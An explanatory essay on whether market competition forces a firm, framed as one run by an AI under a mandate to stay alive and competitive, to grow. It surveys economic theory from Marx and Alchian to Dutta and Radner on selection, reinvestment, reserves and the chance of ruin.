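# Does competition force an AI-run firm to grow?

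## What it means to keep a company alive and competitive

In economics, a growth imperative is a condition under which a firm must expand to survive. The popular version, "grow or die," holds that rivals keep getting bigger or better, and that a firm that stands still loses its customers to them. Economists disagree about whether competition works this way. The question now comes up in AI because researchers and companies have begun to put AI agents in charge of simulated and real businesses. An AI tasked with keeping a company going may conclude that it needs ever more money, equipment and customers. Whether it is right depends on what markets reward and on exactly what the task is.

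A hypothetical small firm has 200,000 dollars in cash and an average profit of 100,000 dollars a year, but its profits vary widely and in some years it loses money. Its owners hand over pricing, purchasing, hiring and investment to an AI system. It is now an AI-run firm, a company whose operating and strategic decisions come mainly from an AI, whoever owns it. The owners' mandate, their instruction about what the AI should achieve for the company, is to keep it alive and competitive.

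### Costs, profit and cash

Part of the swing in profits comes from fixed costs, such as rent and salaries, which stay the same however much the firm sells. Variable costs, such as materials and packaging, rise and fall with sales. Suppose that in an average year the firm has sales of 1,000,000 dollars, variable costs of 600,000 and fixed costs of 300,000, leaving a profit of 100,000. If sales fall by a quarter, variable costs drop to 450,000 but fixed costs don't change, and the profit disappears. If sales fall by half, the firm loses 100,000. If sales rise by a quarter, the profit doubles.

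Profit is also different from cash. According to McGraw Hill's *The Four Basic Financial Statements*, an income statement reports a period's revenues less its expenses, while a cash flow statement reports the money that came in and went out. A customer who takes delivery in December and pays in February adds to this year's profit and next year's cash. A firm that buys a 100,000-dollar machine with a ten-year life spends the cash at once, but its profit falls by only about 10,000 dollars a year. A firm can therefore run out of money in a profitable year. Fast growth makes this more likely, since the firm pays for stock and staff before its new customers pay. A firm reaches ruin when it runs out of cash and credit and has to stop, whether or not it is profitable.

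### Three readings of "alive"

The plainest reading of "keep the company alive" is that the firm should never be ruined, which no plan can guarantee. A firm with a 2 percent chance of ruin every year has an 82 percent chance of lasting ten years and a 13 percent chance of lasting a hundred. Its chance of survival keeps falling toward zero unless the yearly risk keeps shrinking. An AI that took "never" literally would always have a reason to reduce the risk further, however safe the firm already was.

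If the owners instead want the firm to last five years, the same 2 percent risk gives it a 90 percent chance of doing so, and the AI can compare plans by how much they raise or lower that chance. But the mandate gives the AI no reason to care about the firm's condition after that, so it could let the equipment wear out or take on debts that fall due in year six.

"Alive" can also mean that the company continues to exist in law. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which applies to many American companies, a corporation has perpetual succession unless its certificate of incorporation states a limited duration. A buyer could therefore acquire every share and the corporation would still exist. When one company merges into another, however, the Delaware Code provides that the absorbed company's separate existence ceases and its property and debts pass to the survivor. Customers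 and staff might notice no difference between the two sales, but under the legal reading only the share purchase would fulfill the AI's mandate. The cheapest way to satisfy that reading would be to stop operating, leave the 200,000 dollars in the bank and pay the annual fees, though the owners presumably want the company to stay in business.

Statistical agencies have had to answer the same question to count business deaths, and their answers differ. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics follows each business through changes of name or ownership, and records a workplace's death once it has reported no employment for four consecutive quarters. Eurostat (2024), the EU's statistical office, does not count mergers and takeovers as deaths. It even treats an enterprise as a survivor when its legal unit is no longer active, provided that a new unit set up for the purpose has taken over its activity.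 Eurostat also accepts turnover or investment, not only employment, as a sign of activity. An AI-run firm with no employees could therefore be counted as active in Europe but not in the US.

None of these definitions mentions bankruptcy. Exit means that a firm stops doing business, and bankruptcy is a court procedure for dealing with debts. According to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, Chapter 7 of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code provides for the sale of the debtor's property to pay creditors, while a business in Chapter 11 may keep operating under a repayment plan that its creditors and the court must approve. A Chapter 11 debtor may instead propose to liquidate and close, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Minnesota. So a bankrupt firm may survive, and a firm with no debts may exit because its owners retire. The number of exits therefore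 does not show how many firms failed financially.

### Three readings of "competitive"

In the most modest sense, a firm stays alive and competitive if it covers its costs at the prices customers will pay. The economist Paul Krugman took this view of companies in *Competitiveness* (1994), an essay arguing mainly that countries do not compete as companies do. He wrote that calling a corporation uncompetitive means that its market position is unsustainable and that it will cease to exist unless it improves. A firm that pays its workers, suppliers and lenders passes this test whatever its size.

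Owners may instead want the firm to keep its market share, a goal that can require growth without anyone noticing. If the market expands by 8 percent a year, the firm has to sell 8 percent more each year to keep its share. The firm can shrink and still meet the goal if the market is shrinking too.

The third reading is that the firm should beat its rivals, a mandate that two AI-run firms in the same market could not both fulfil. Krugman describes Coca-Cola and Pepsi as almost purely rivals, because one tends to lose when the other succeeds. On this reading, success depends on how a firm performs compared with its rivals rather than on how much it earns. A firm can fall behind even in its most profitable year, or win while losing money if its rivals lose more.

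The difference matters when a rival cuts its prices by 10 percent. If the example firm matches the cut and keeps all its customers, its revenue falls to 900,000 dollars, its costs stay at 900,000 and it breaks even. If it holds its prices and loses a quarter of its customers, it also breaks even, on sales of 750,000. An AI that aims only to cover costs has no reason this year to prefer either response. An AI that aims to keep market share has to match the cut, and one that aims to beat the rival might go lower still and pay for the losses out of the 200,000 dollars, risking the company's survival to make it more competitive.

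"Alive" and "competitive" each have three readings, which give nine possible mandates. None of them is profit maximization, or choosing the plan with the highest expected profit. A plan with a sizeable chance of ruin can still have the highest expected profit if its gains in the good outcomes are large enough.

### Reserves and expansion

"Accumulating resources" is just as ambiguous. It may mean building reserves of cash, or of assets the firm can quickly turn into cash, to protect against losses. Or it may mean expansion, which is spending on things such as capacity, staff, stock or marketing so that the firm can make or sell more. Both can make the firm richer, but they draw on the same money.

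Gordon and Rosenthal (2000), in *Capitalism's Growth Imperative*, build this conflict into a model of a single firm. They divide the firm's wealth *W* into capital *K*, which they value at cost, and money *M*, which is cash and other financial claims minus debts:

*W* = *K* + *M*

Money changes from one period to the next according to

*M*(*t*+1) = *M*(*t*)(1 + *r*) + *P*(*t*) − *C*(*t*) − *I*(*t*)

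where *r* is the interest rate, *P* the gross profit on production, *C* the overheads and payouts to owners, and *I* the spending on capital. A dollar of investment leaves *M* and enters *K*. The firm's wealth is the same the moment afterwards, but it has a dollar less with which to meet a loss.

This example ignores interest and assumes that profits and losses arrive in cash and that the owners draw nothing. The example firm starts the year with 200,000 dollars. If it doesn't expand, it has 300,000 after an average year and 100,000 after a year in which it loses 100,000. If the AI spends 150,000 on new capacity at the start of the year, the firm has 150,000 after an average year. After a bad year, it is 50,000 short and is ruined unless it can borrow that amount.

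New capacity usually also brings new fixed costs. If these come to 100,000 dollars a year, the sales the firm needs to break even rise from 750,000 to 1,000,000 dollars. Its old level of sales, which used to earn a profit of 100,000, then earns nothing, and the firm depends on customers it has not yet found. If they come, the expansion pays for itself and can rebuild the reserves later, but the AI has to commit the money before it knows whether they will.

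Retained earnings, the profit that a firm keeps instead of paying it to its owners, fund both safety and growth. They may no longer be cash, because the firm may have already spent last year's retained profit on a delivery van. If the owners take out the full 100,000 every year, the AI has only the original 200,000 to divide between the two.

Outside finance, from loans or new shares, loosens the constraint. A loan lets the firm buy equipment without spending its cash. But on Gordon and Rosenthal's measure, borrowing 150,000 dollars to buy machines lowers *M* as much as paying cash, because *M* is net of debt. Interest also adds to the firm's fixed costs, and lenders tend to be least willing to lend in the years when a firm most needs the money. Selling new shares raises money without debt, but the new owners are entitled to part of the profit, and a small firm with erratic earnings may not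 find any buyers.

### The "grow or die" inference

The step from "stay alive" to "grow" depends on market selection, in which some firms gain market share and others shrink or exit because of how they perform. Nobody has to direct this process. Customers move to the cheaper or better product, lenders prefer borrowers who repay, and owners close businesses that lose money. A firm's position can worsen even if the firm doesn't change, because costs that were low enough ten years ago may be too high once rivals have reduced theirs.

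*The growth imperative*, a lesson in an online business course, turns this process into a rule for managers. If competitors grow and a firm does not, the firm loses market share and becomes weaker over time, until it ends in a sale or in decline and debt. The lesson exempts small family-run businesses such as dry cleaners, an exemption that might well cover the firm in the example. Written out in steps, the inference is:

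1. Rivals improve or expand.
2. The market drives out firms that fall behind their rivals.
3. Growth prevents a firm from falling behind.
4. So a firm that wants to survive has to grow.

As it stands, the conclusion does not follow, because step 3 makes growth one way of keeping up, not the only way. The American Management Association's *The "Grow or Die" Lie* proposes "Improve or Die" instead. A business has to keep improving what it offers customers, and do so better than its competitors, but it need not get bigger at every opportunity. A firm that spends 30,000 dollars on software and saves 20,000 a year in costs has improved without expanding.

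The inference also relies on two senses of "falling behind". If it means being smaller than rivals, growth prevents it by definition, but it is unclear why the market should drive out a small firm that covers its costs. If it means having higher costs or lower quality, the threat is easier to see, but growth helps only where a larger firm can produce more cheaply or better than a smaller one. A defender of the inference has to show that size improves performance or find another argument for the conclusion.

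There are three views of what market selection rewards. The growth view holds that firms have to grow. Gordon and Rosenthal defend a version of it based on the uncertainty of profits rather than the progress of rivals. The solvency view holds that the market removes firms that cannot cover their costs and leaves the rest alone, however slowly they grow. Its classic statement is the economist Armen Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), which made positive profits, rather than maximum profits, the condition of survival. An AI that accepted this view would attend to its costs and reserves before seeking new customers. The weak-selection view holds that markets sort firms too slowly, and with too much luck, to force any particular plan on a firm. Badly run firms can last for years and well-run firms can fail, so the AI's choice between saving and expanding would depend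 far more on its mandate than on competition.

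## The case that competition forces firms to grow

Karl Marx argued in *Capital Volume One* (1867) that competition forces capitalists to grow. A capitalist divides the surplus from production between his own consumption and new capital, but Marx thought competition took away most of his freedom to set the proportions. It imposes "external coercive laws" on each capitalist, who has to keep extending his capital to preserve it. Marx contrasted this with a miser's hoarding, which comes from the miser's character. On his account, replacing a greedy owner with a modest one would therefore change little. The same reasoning would apply to an AI manager that had no use for money.

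In the third volume of *Capital*, in the part titled *The Law of the Tendency of the Rate of Profit to Fall*, Marx argues that firms have to improve production and expand its scale "under penalty of ruin" just to preserve their capital, because constant changes in methods of production reduce the value of the equipment they already own. Suppose a firm makes 10,000 units a year at 8 dollars each and sells them for 9. A rival buys a machine that lowers its own cost to 6 dollars a unit, and cuts its price to 7. If the firm matches that price, it loses 10,000 dollars a year, even though its equipment works as well as before. If the new machine brings the cost down to 6 dollars only at 20,000 units a year, the firm has to double its sales to match the rival's cost. If the machine can do so at 10,000 units, the firm only has to replace its equipment.

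Marx linked improvement and expansion because he believed that productivity depends on scale, and that larger capitals therefore beat smaller ones. His conclusion holds only to the extent that an industry has economies of scale, meaning that cost per unit falls as output rises. He also expected limits to how far large capitals would absorb small ones. He wrote that this process would soon make capitalist production collapse if other tendencies did not keep dispersing capital.

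He also thought that large firms had an advantage in accumulation itself. A firm with a capital of 1,000 that earns 10 percent makes 100, while a firm with a capital of 100 that earns 20 percent makes only 20, so the large firm can accumulate more. But if both firms reinvest everything, the small firm's share of their joint capital rises from 9.1 to 9.8 percent, because its capital grows at a faster rate.

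### Selection for profit

Economists in the 1950s used a similar mechanism to defend the assumption that firms maximize profit against the objection that real managers don't calculate that way. According to *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007), Alchian thought that a firm only had to be better than its actual competitors to succeed, even if every firm loafed. Stephen Enke replied in 1951 that loafing could not last where firms actively competed. In the long run, only firms that had come close to the best possible plan, by luck or by skill, would earn the normal profits they needed to survive.

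Suppose a product sells for $12 and costs one firm $10 to make and another $11, including a normal return to the owners. Both firms are profitable, but the first firm's profits pay for expansion and attract imitators, and the extra output pushes the price down toward $10. The second firm then loses up to a dollar on every unit, even though it has changed nothing. Its rivals have raised the survival bar, the level of cost or quality that a firm has to reach to cover its costs. Enke made an exception for isolated monopolies, which have no rivals to raise the bar.

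Milton Friedman made growth an explicit part of the argument in 1953. He argued that a business whose managers maximize returns, whether by habit, chance or calculation, "will prosper and acquire resources with which to expand". A business that doesn't maximize returns loses resources and can continue only if someone adds more from outside. Friedman concluded that economists could treat firms as if they maximized profit, because the market would have removed most of those that did not.

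In this passage, Friedman treats growth as a reward for profitable behavior, and he does not claim that a profitable firm has to spend its money on expansion. An argument for a growth imperative needs the further premise that firms that don't spend the money will fall behind firms that do.

Selection can be severe without that addition. *Natural Selection, Irrationality and Monopolistic Competition* (Luo, 2009) models an industry in which one new firm arrives each period, with a randomly drawn output that it keeps for life. A firm leaves when its accumulated profits turn negative, and survival gets harder because new firms arrive, not because old ones grow. Given enough time, low entry costs and firms that are small relative to the market, the survivors are those that happened to start with the best technology, the most favorable demand and the profit-maximizing output. The market ends up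 much as Enke said it would, although no firm has grown. The survivors even stay below minimum efficient scale, the smallest output at which cost per unit is about as low as it can get, because each sells a slightly different product with limited demand.

### How reinvested profits compound

The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter supplied the missing step from profit to growth in work that culminated in a 1982 book. In their account, firms follow decision rules learned from experience or found by luck, and some rules earn a higher return on capital than others. Each firm reinvests its profit in capacity, so a firm with a better rule can buy more capacity, earn the higher return on that too, and buy still more the next year. Its lead over a firm with a worse rule widens even if neither changes its rule or pays attention to the other.

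If two firms start with equal capital and reinvest returns of *r*₁ and *r*₂ a year, the first firm's share of their joint capital after *t* years is

(1 + *r*₁)^*t* / [(1 + *r*₁)^*t* + (1 + *r*₂)^*t*]

If the first firm earns 10 percent a year and the second earns 5 percent, the first has about 51 percent of the capital after one year, 72 percent after 20 years and 91 percent after 50. The change in any single year is small.

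However, the second firm's capital still grows more than elevenfold in 50 years, and it looks small only beside a rival that has grown 117-fold. This arithmetic assumes that returns stay constant, and Nelson and Winter likewise assumed fixed prices, as Blume and Easley point out. But in most markets, customers would not buy that much more at the old price. If the extra output lowers both firms' returns by ten percentage points, the first firm breaks even, while the second loses 5 percent of its capital a year, or about half of it every 14 years.

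At that point the second firm has to change, but growing will not help it. If it borrows to build more capacity and runs the new capacity by the same rule, it loses 5 percent a year on the new capital too, and also pays interest. It has to find a better rule or leave the industry while it still has capital to withdraw. Compounding therefore puts the less profitable firm at a disadvantage that it cannot escape simply by investing faster.

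A firm that relies on retained earnings grows at its rate of return times the share of profit it keeps, so payouts to owners slow its growth. If the 10 percent firm pays out three-fifths of its profit, it grows at 4 percent a year. The 5 percent firm, if it keeps all its profit, overtakes it and has about 62 percent of their joint capital after 50 years. An AI-run firm with a mandate to hold its market share therefore has a reason to pay its owners less. An AI that only had to cover the firm's costs would have no such reason until prices began to fall.

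### Expanding at the expense of profit

The firms discussed so far gain ground by earning and keeping more, but Mark Schaffer (1989) and Fernando Vega-Redondo (1997) found conditions under which a firm can gain ground by earning less. In their models, success depends on relative performance, as it does under a mandate to beat rivals. When a market has few firms, one firm can reduce its rivals' profits by more than it reduces its own.

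Two firms, A and B, sell the same product. The price is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 10 to make.

| A's output | B's output | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 40 | 900 | 900 |
| 45 | 30 | 25 | 675 | 450 |
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 45 | 22.5 | 32.5 | 1,012.50 | 506.25 |

When both make 30 units, neither can raise its own profit by changing its output alone. If A expands to 45, its profit falls by 225, but B's falls by 450 and A pulls ahead. The lower price costs each firm 15 on every unit, and A has the additional sales to make up for part of the loss. In general, A's lead over B equals the margin on each unit times the difference in their outputs:

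A's profit − B's profit = (price − 10) × (A's output − B's output)

As long as the price is above cost, the larger firm is ahead.

Vega-Redondo modelled this as a process in which firms copy the output of whichever firm earned the most in the last period, and occasionally try another output at random. Suppose A and B each produce 30 units. A happens to try 45 and earns more than B, so B copies it, and both now earn nothing. If A then cuts back to 30, its profit rises from 0 to 450, but B's rises to 675, so A copies B and returns to 45. Friedman, Huck and colleagues explain that a firm that imitates in this way overlooks how prices fall as output rises. The firms end at the Walrasian outcome, in which the price equals the cost of one more unit. *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2004) extends the result to other contests, including those in which rivals spend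 resources to win a prize or draw on a common pool.

This is the best argument that a firm may have to expand even when expanding is unprofitable, though only up to a limit. Once total output reaches 90, the price no longer exceeds cost, and a firm that grows further loses more than its rival. The firm is therefore under pressure only to reach a particular size, and it can stay there once it does.

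The argument also needs survival to depend on relative profit. In the table it doesn't, since B still earns 450 after A expands and could carry on indefinitely. But if each firm also has fixed costs of 500, survival does depend on relative performance, because A's expansion leaves B unable to cover its costs. Each firm earns 400 before the expansion. Afterwards A earns 175 and B loses 50, so a B with 200 in reserves runs out of money after four periods. A could then sell its 45 units at a price of 55 and earn 1,525.

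Yet B's best response is to shrink. If it cuts its output to 22.5, the price recovers to 32.5 and B earns 6.25 after fixed costs, just enough to survive. If B also grows to 45, both firms lose 500 a period, and the one with smaller reserves fails first. An AI with a mandate to keep its company alive would therefore do better to give up some market share.

The argument also assumes that the firms sell the same product, are few in number, and will copy success without asking what caused it. With hundreds of firms, the distinction almost disappears, since each firm's most profitable output is already close to the competitive one. The firms must also have equal costs. *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior* (Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues, 2010) proves that Vega-Redondo's result fails if costs differ even slightly. In the 2008 working-paper version, the difference is in fixed costs.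 Suppose that both firms make 45 units and that only B has a fixed cost, of 10. If A cuts its output to 44, the price rises to 11. A earns 44 and B earns 35, so B copies the cut. Output can now drift down as well as up, and over the long run the firms spend some time at every output they might share.

However, when Apesteguia and colleagues ran the asymmetric market as an experiment, the Walrasian outcome still predicted what people did. Firms that watch their rivals closely may therefore overexpand even where the theory gives them no strong reason to. But the experiment only tested how people play a market game, so it does not show that firms that refuse to overexpand go out of business.

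### Running to stay in place

Biologists use the name Red Queen for an evolutionary race in which every species has to keep adapting just to hold its position. The name comes from the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay where she is. William Barnett and Morten Hansen applied the idea to companies in *The Red Queen in Organizational Evolution* (1996). A firm under competitive pressure looks for ways to do better. If it finds them, it becomes a stronger competitor, so its rivals start looking too. Their improvements then put the first firm under pressure again.

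They tested this on the failure rates of retail banks in Illinois over most of the twentieth century. If firms learn from competing, a bank's history of rivalry should affect its chances of survival, apart from how many rivals it faces today. Banks with more recent competitive experience were less likely to fail, and rivals with such experience were more dangerous. Experience from the distant past made a bank more likely to fail, presumably because it had learned lessons that no longer applied. Banks also did worse if they had faced many generations of competitors, since adapting to one could leave them poorly suited to another.

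This supports the first two steps of "grow or die", that rivals improve and that firms which fall behind are in danger, but not the third, that growth keeps a firm from falling behind. Barnett and Hansen linked survival to experience of competition. A bank can learn to judge borrowers better or process checks more cheaply without opening another branch. Some of this learning may have led banks to grow, but growth would then be one result of becoming more competitive, and the study gives no reason to think that a bank that grew without learning would have been safer. Some banks may also have had more experience because they were stronger to begin with and so lasted long enough to acquire it.

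The finding about old experience also fits poorly with a simple rule of constant improvement. A firm that has spent years perfecting its response to one set of rivals may be worse off once those rivals are gone.

### Where Friedman's claim holds and fails

Friedman assumed that profitable firms gain resources and unprofitable ones lose them. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, worked out what follows if retained earnings are a firm's only source of money. Each firm in their model has one owner, cannot borrow or sell shares, and sells its product a period after buying the inputs. If two owners are equally patient and one firm has a consistently higher return, the other firm's share of all capital goes to zero, even if the firms are in different industries. But a firm that is the only producer of something people need is safe, because the price of its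 product would rise without limit as it shrank.

If the owners are not equally patient, the more profitable firm can disappear. Blume and Easley represent patience by a discount factor *β* between 0 and 1, the weight an owner puts on the next period relative to this one. Survival depends on *β* times the gross return, compounded over many periods. In their worked examples, an owner reinvests the fraction *β* of revenue. A firm that returns 1.10 dollars for each dollar invested and reinvests 90 percent of its revenue has 0.99 dollars to invest in the next period. A firm that returns 1.05 dollars and reinvests 96 percent has 1.008 dollars. The first firm slowly disappears, although it earns more on each dollar invested.

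However, nobody forces the impatient owner out. He lets his firm decline because he prefers to take more money early. So even in the setting most favorable to the growth view, competition does not compel owners to accumulate regardless of what they want, as Marx thought it did. It only ensures that those who accumulate end up with most of the capital. An AI with a mandate to keep the firm in business indefinitely would have to reinvest more than this owner chooses to.

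Blume and Easley also found that reinvestment can destroy good firms. Suppose two firms specialize in different products that customers want to use together. After a profitable period, the first firm buys more inputs and makes too much, so the price of its product collapses and it takes a heavy loss. Meanwhile, the second firm profits from a shortage of its own product, reinvests, and overproduces in the next period. If customers are unwilling enough to substitute one product for the other, these swings never end.

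They then added two firms whose methods were inferior to a combination of the first two. When the products were hard enough to substitute, only the two inferior firms survived. In simulations, a newcomer with one of the better methods lost everything to them even if it started with a third of all the capital. If the two efficient firms merged and decided jointly how much to invest in each product, they would drive the others out. Nelson and Winter had noticed the underlying difficulty. The most profitable rule under one set of prices may not be the most profitable under another, and growth itself changes prices. This can hurt even an efficient firm if its manager expands whenever the previous year was good.

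Outside investors can withhold money from a bad firm before it has wasted any, but whether they do depends on their forecasts. In Blume and Easley's model, if every investor forecasts correctly, badly run firms never receive funds, so competition has none to eliminate. If some investors are wrong, the bad firms last as long as those investors have money, which can be forever. In one example, a first investor expects the prices that would prevail if everybody forecast correctly, and a second puts part of his money into an inferior firm. The second investor's mistakes move the actual prices, so the first investor's forecasts are wrong too. The first investor ends up with all the wealth only if he starts with more than about 99.94 percent of it; otherwise, the inferior firm keeps receiving money.

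Friedman acknowledged that an unprofitable business could survive on outside resources, and Blume and Easley show that it can do so indefinitely. How far the growth view applies to an AI-run firm therefore depends partly on who finances it. The small firm with 200,000 dollars in cash and few prospects of a loan is close to the model without capital markets, in which firms with low returns eventually fail. A subsidiary of a rich parent company can lose money for as long as the parent is willing to cover the losses.

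The firms in Blume and Easley's model know what each investment will return, so none of the results involve chance. Blume and Easley conjecture that if profits were random, selection would favor the decision rules with the highest expected logarithm of revenue, a measure that gives a large loss more weight than an equal gain. In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, Dutta and Radner (1999) proved that in their own model, a firm that maximizes its expected discounted payouts to owners is certain to go bankrupt eventually. Friedman's claim may therefore fail when profits are random, even without outside finance.

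## The case that survival depends on solvency rather than growth

If a firm can maximize profit and still be certain to go bankrupt, survival must depend on something other than maximizing profit. The solvency view, which goes back to Alchian's 1950 article, holds that any profit is enough for a firm to survive, and that the firm can put the money in the bank instead of expanding.

### Positive profits, not maximum profits

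Alchian thought firms could not maximize profit even if they tried. Suppose one plan has a higher average profit than another but also a greater chance of a loss. Either could turn out better, so a manager cannot know in advance which will earn more. Choosing the plan with the higher average ignores the difference in risk that made the choice hard.

In *One Analogy Can Hide Another*, Levallois (2008) traces this concern to Alchian's work at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the US Air Force. Alchian tested the formulas that aircraft makers used to predict labor costs and found an average error of 25 percent over a run of 1,000 planes. If two programs differed in cost by less than the likely error, nobody could tell beforehand which would cost less.

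The market can favor firms with suitable methods even if they chose those methods by luck. Alchian imagined thousands of travelers who leave Chicago on roads they have picked at random, when only one road has gas stations. Before long, everyone still moving is on that road, and an observer might praise them for planning ahead. If the stations move to another road, a different set of travelers keeps going, although nobody has changed direction. In the same way, a rise in wages favors firms that already happen to use little labor. These firms may grow relative to the others, but in Alchian's account they grow because their methods are suitable, and they do not need to grow to survive.

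Luck can also keep a firm going for a long time. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its two players are level again. About a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and about a dozen after a thousand years if the players left the game to their heirs. A company's survival for a century is therefore weak evidence of good management unless one knows how many companies started at the same time.

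Economists have often cited Alchian's article as showing that firms behave as if they maximized profit. Rosolino Candela, writing for Econlib in 2021, calls this a misreading. He traces the label "Alchian Thesis" to a 1980 book by Mark Blaug, and the interpretation to the influence of Friedman's 1953 essay. Alchian wrote that his own criterion had "no implications of 'profit maximization'". Levallois, however, reads Alchian as trusting that an industry would eventually consist of maximizing firms, because the most profitable would expand and the others would disappear.

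Candela's reading fits Alchian's article better than Levallois's does. Alchian expected selection to favor better methods over worse ones, but he left open how close to the best the survivors would come. He did say that survival may push firms toward the best possible methods, which gives Levallois some support, but he warned that an economist who expects them to get there may be "pushing his luck too far". The market can select only from what firms have tried, and conditions may change before trial and error finds the best plan.

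### The chance of ruin

Alchian's condition says little about cash, though a run of bad years can ruin a firm that makes money on average. He ended his article by calling for a marriage of economics and the mathematics of random processes. Dutta and Radner took that route, treating a firm's reserves as a stock that fluctuates at random:

*Y*(*t*) = *x* + *X*(*t*) − *W*(*t*)

Here *x* is the cash the firm starts with, *X*(*t*) its accumulated earnings and *W*(*t*) its accumulated payouts to owners. Earnings average *m* a year, with a standard deviation of *s*, and good or bad luck in one period does not affect the next. The firm fails the first time *Y* reaches zero. If it pays nothing out, its chance of eventual ruin is

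exp(−2*mx*/*s*²) if *m* is positive, and 1 otherwise.

The form is exponential because a firm with 600,000 dollars must fall to 400,000 and then to 200,000 before it can lose everything. Each fall of 200,000 is equally likely, because the firm's chances of gains and losses do not depend on how much cash it has. The chance of losing 600,000 is therefore the cube of the chance of losing 200,000. Only a function of the form exp(−*kx*) behaves this way for every *x*.

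The value of *k* can be found from a period so short that the firm cannot fail within it. The chance of ruin at the start must equal the average of the possible chances at the end, so exp(−*k* × earnings) must average 1. If earnings over a period of length *t* are normally distributed, that average is exp[(−*km* + *k*²*s*²/2)*t*], which equals 1 when *k* = 2*m*/*s*².

The example firm has 200,000 dollars in cash and an average profit of 100,000 a year. If the standard deviation is 300,000, about two-thirds of its years fall between a loss of 200,000 and a profit of 400,000. Its chance of eventual ruin is exp(−0.44), or about 64 percent, compared with 26 percent if it had 600,000 dollars. Most of the danger comes early, before the firm has had time to save. In this model, the firm with 200,000 dollars has a 58 percent chance of failing within five years, so even an AI appointed to run the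 firm for five years should worry about reserves.

Payouts to owners reduce the average growth of reserves. If the owners take a fixed 50,000 a year, *m* in the formula falls from 100,000 to 50,000. The table gives the chance of eventual ruin at different levels of reserves.

| Reserves | 100,000 a year left after payouts | 50,000 a year left after payouts | Nothing left after payouts |
|---|---|---|---|
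| 200,000 | 64% | 80% | 100% |
| 600,000 | 26% | 51% | 100% |
| 1,200,000 | 7% | 26% | 100% |
| 2,000,000 | 1% | 11% | 100% |

If the owners draw out the whole average profit every year, the firm is certain to be ruined eventually. Its average gain is then zero, as in Borel's coin-tossing games, which all end eventually. If the owners draw nothing, every additional $312,000 in reserves halves the chance of ruin.

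Steadier earnings also help a firm survive, even if they are lower. Suppose the AI can switch the firm to a line of business that earns 70,000 a year on average, with a standard deviation of 200,000. The firm gives up 30 percent of its average profit, but its chance of ruin with 200,000 in reserve falls from 64 to 50 percent. Dutta and Radner show that a manager who cares only about survival should choose the business with the highest ratio of average earnings to variance, *m*/*s*², and pay out nothing. So a larger business with a higher average profit can carry a greater risk of ruin.

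### Why a profit maximizer fails

Dutta and Radner define profit as the money that owners actually receive, with later payments discounted at the interest rate. They decided against defining it as earnings. Every payout brings a firm closer to ruin, so a firm that maximized the discounted value of its earnings would never pay its owners anything.

The definition of profit matters to Dutta and Radner's dispute with the market selection argument. Nelson and Winter used the word to mean earnings, and Dutta and Radner accept that the market would select the firms that maximized earnings. An AI told only to maximize profit could hoard every dollar or pay out regularly, depending on which meaning it adopted.

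If the owners want payouts, a dollar kept in the firm costs them a dollar today but makes the firm more likely to last long enough to pay them later. At an interest rate of 5 percent, one more dollar kept in the example firm is worth about $2.50 to its owners when reserves are $200,000, $1.34 when they are $600,000, and exactly $1 when they are about $1.2 million. Above that level, the owners do better to take the money out.

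The best plan is therefore to pay out nothing until reserves reach a ceiling *b*, and then to pay out everything above it. Dutta and Radner derive the ceiling from

exp[(*λ* + *θ*)*b*] = (*λ*/*θ*)²

where *θ* and −*λ* are the two solutions for *z* of ½*s*²*z*² + *mz* − *r* = 0, and *r* is the interest rate. At 10 percent interest, the example firm's ceiling falls to about 742,000 dollars, because owners who discount the future more heavily are less willing to wait for their money.

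Any ceiling on a firm's reserves makes its eventual ruin certain. Each time reserves reach the ceiling, there is some chance that a run of losses will use them up before profits can restore them. Because the firm can never save more than the ceiling allows, it faces the same chance after every recovery, and eventually such a run will ruin it. A firm that keeps adding to its reserves can avoid ruin, because each recovery may leave it safer than the last.

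But the owners' interests conflict with the firm's survival only near the ceiling. Below it, a profit maximizer saves everything, just as a manager who cared only about survival would. The two also choose similar projects when cash is short. When the model lets managers choose how much risk to take, the profit maximizer picks the safest ratio of earnings to variance when it is close to ruin, and moves to riskier projects with higher average earnings as its reserves grow. With 200,000 dollars in the bank, the AI running the example firm would act much the same under either mandate.

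### Why investors finance the survivors

A firm that keeps more cash than its owners want might have trouble raising money. If investors financed only profit maximizers, the more cautious firms would never start. Dutta and Radner therefore added a capital market in which investors care only about expected returns.

Suppose investors put 200,000 dollars into the example firm, which promises them 50,000 a year for as long as it lasts and has a 20 percent chance of lasting forever. At 5 percent interest, the expected payments are worth about 295,000 dollars today, so the investors gain by financing it. If the firm maximized payouts instead, the payments would be worth about 617,000. The cautious firm can still raise money unless investors can put all their funds into better offers.

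Whether firms can save depends on how quickly others can copy the best ones. If anyone could copy the most productive business instantly and without limit, investors would finance only profit maximizers in that business, and every firm they financed would eventually fail. If copying takes any time, or if firms differ enough in productivity, the return investors can demand is below what the best firms could pay, which leaves those firms some room to save.

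In Dutta and Radner's example, a manager pays investors just enough to match the market return and leaves his own share in the business. His savings may keep the firm solvent past the point where an otherwise identical profit maximizer would have run out of cash. From then on, the firm pays out less than it earns on average and has a chance of lasting forever. An AI that draws no pay could follow the same plan, provided the owners did not claim the manager's share.

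Firms that never fail accumulate over time. Suppose 100 profit maximizers like the example firm open each year, each with 200,000 dollars. They last 21 years on average, so the number in business levels off at about 2,100. If 100 firms that pay a fixed 50,000 dollars a year also open each year, about 20 of them will never fail. The number of permanent firms then rises by about 20 a year and passes 2,100 after about 105 years. Because it keeps rising while the number of maximizers does not, the share of surviving firms that maximize profit eventually falls toward zero.

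### When size protects a firm

In these examples, extra cash protects the firm but does not help it earn more. In *Profit Maximization with Bankruptcy and Variable Scale*, Radner (1996) lets a firm's assets affect both its average earnings and its risk. He limits how much larger firms gain from their size, noting that without this limit the highest possible profit would be either infinite or zero. If owners can withdraw any amount at any time, the best plan still has a ceiling, and ruin is still certain.

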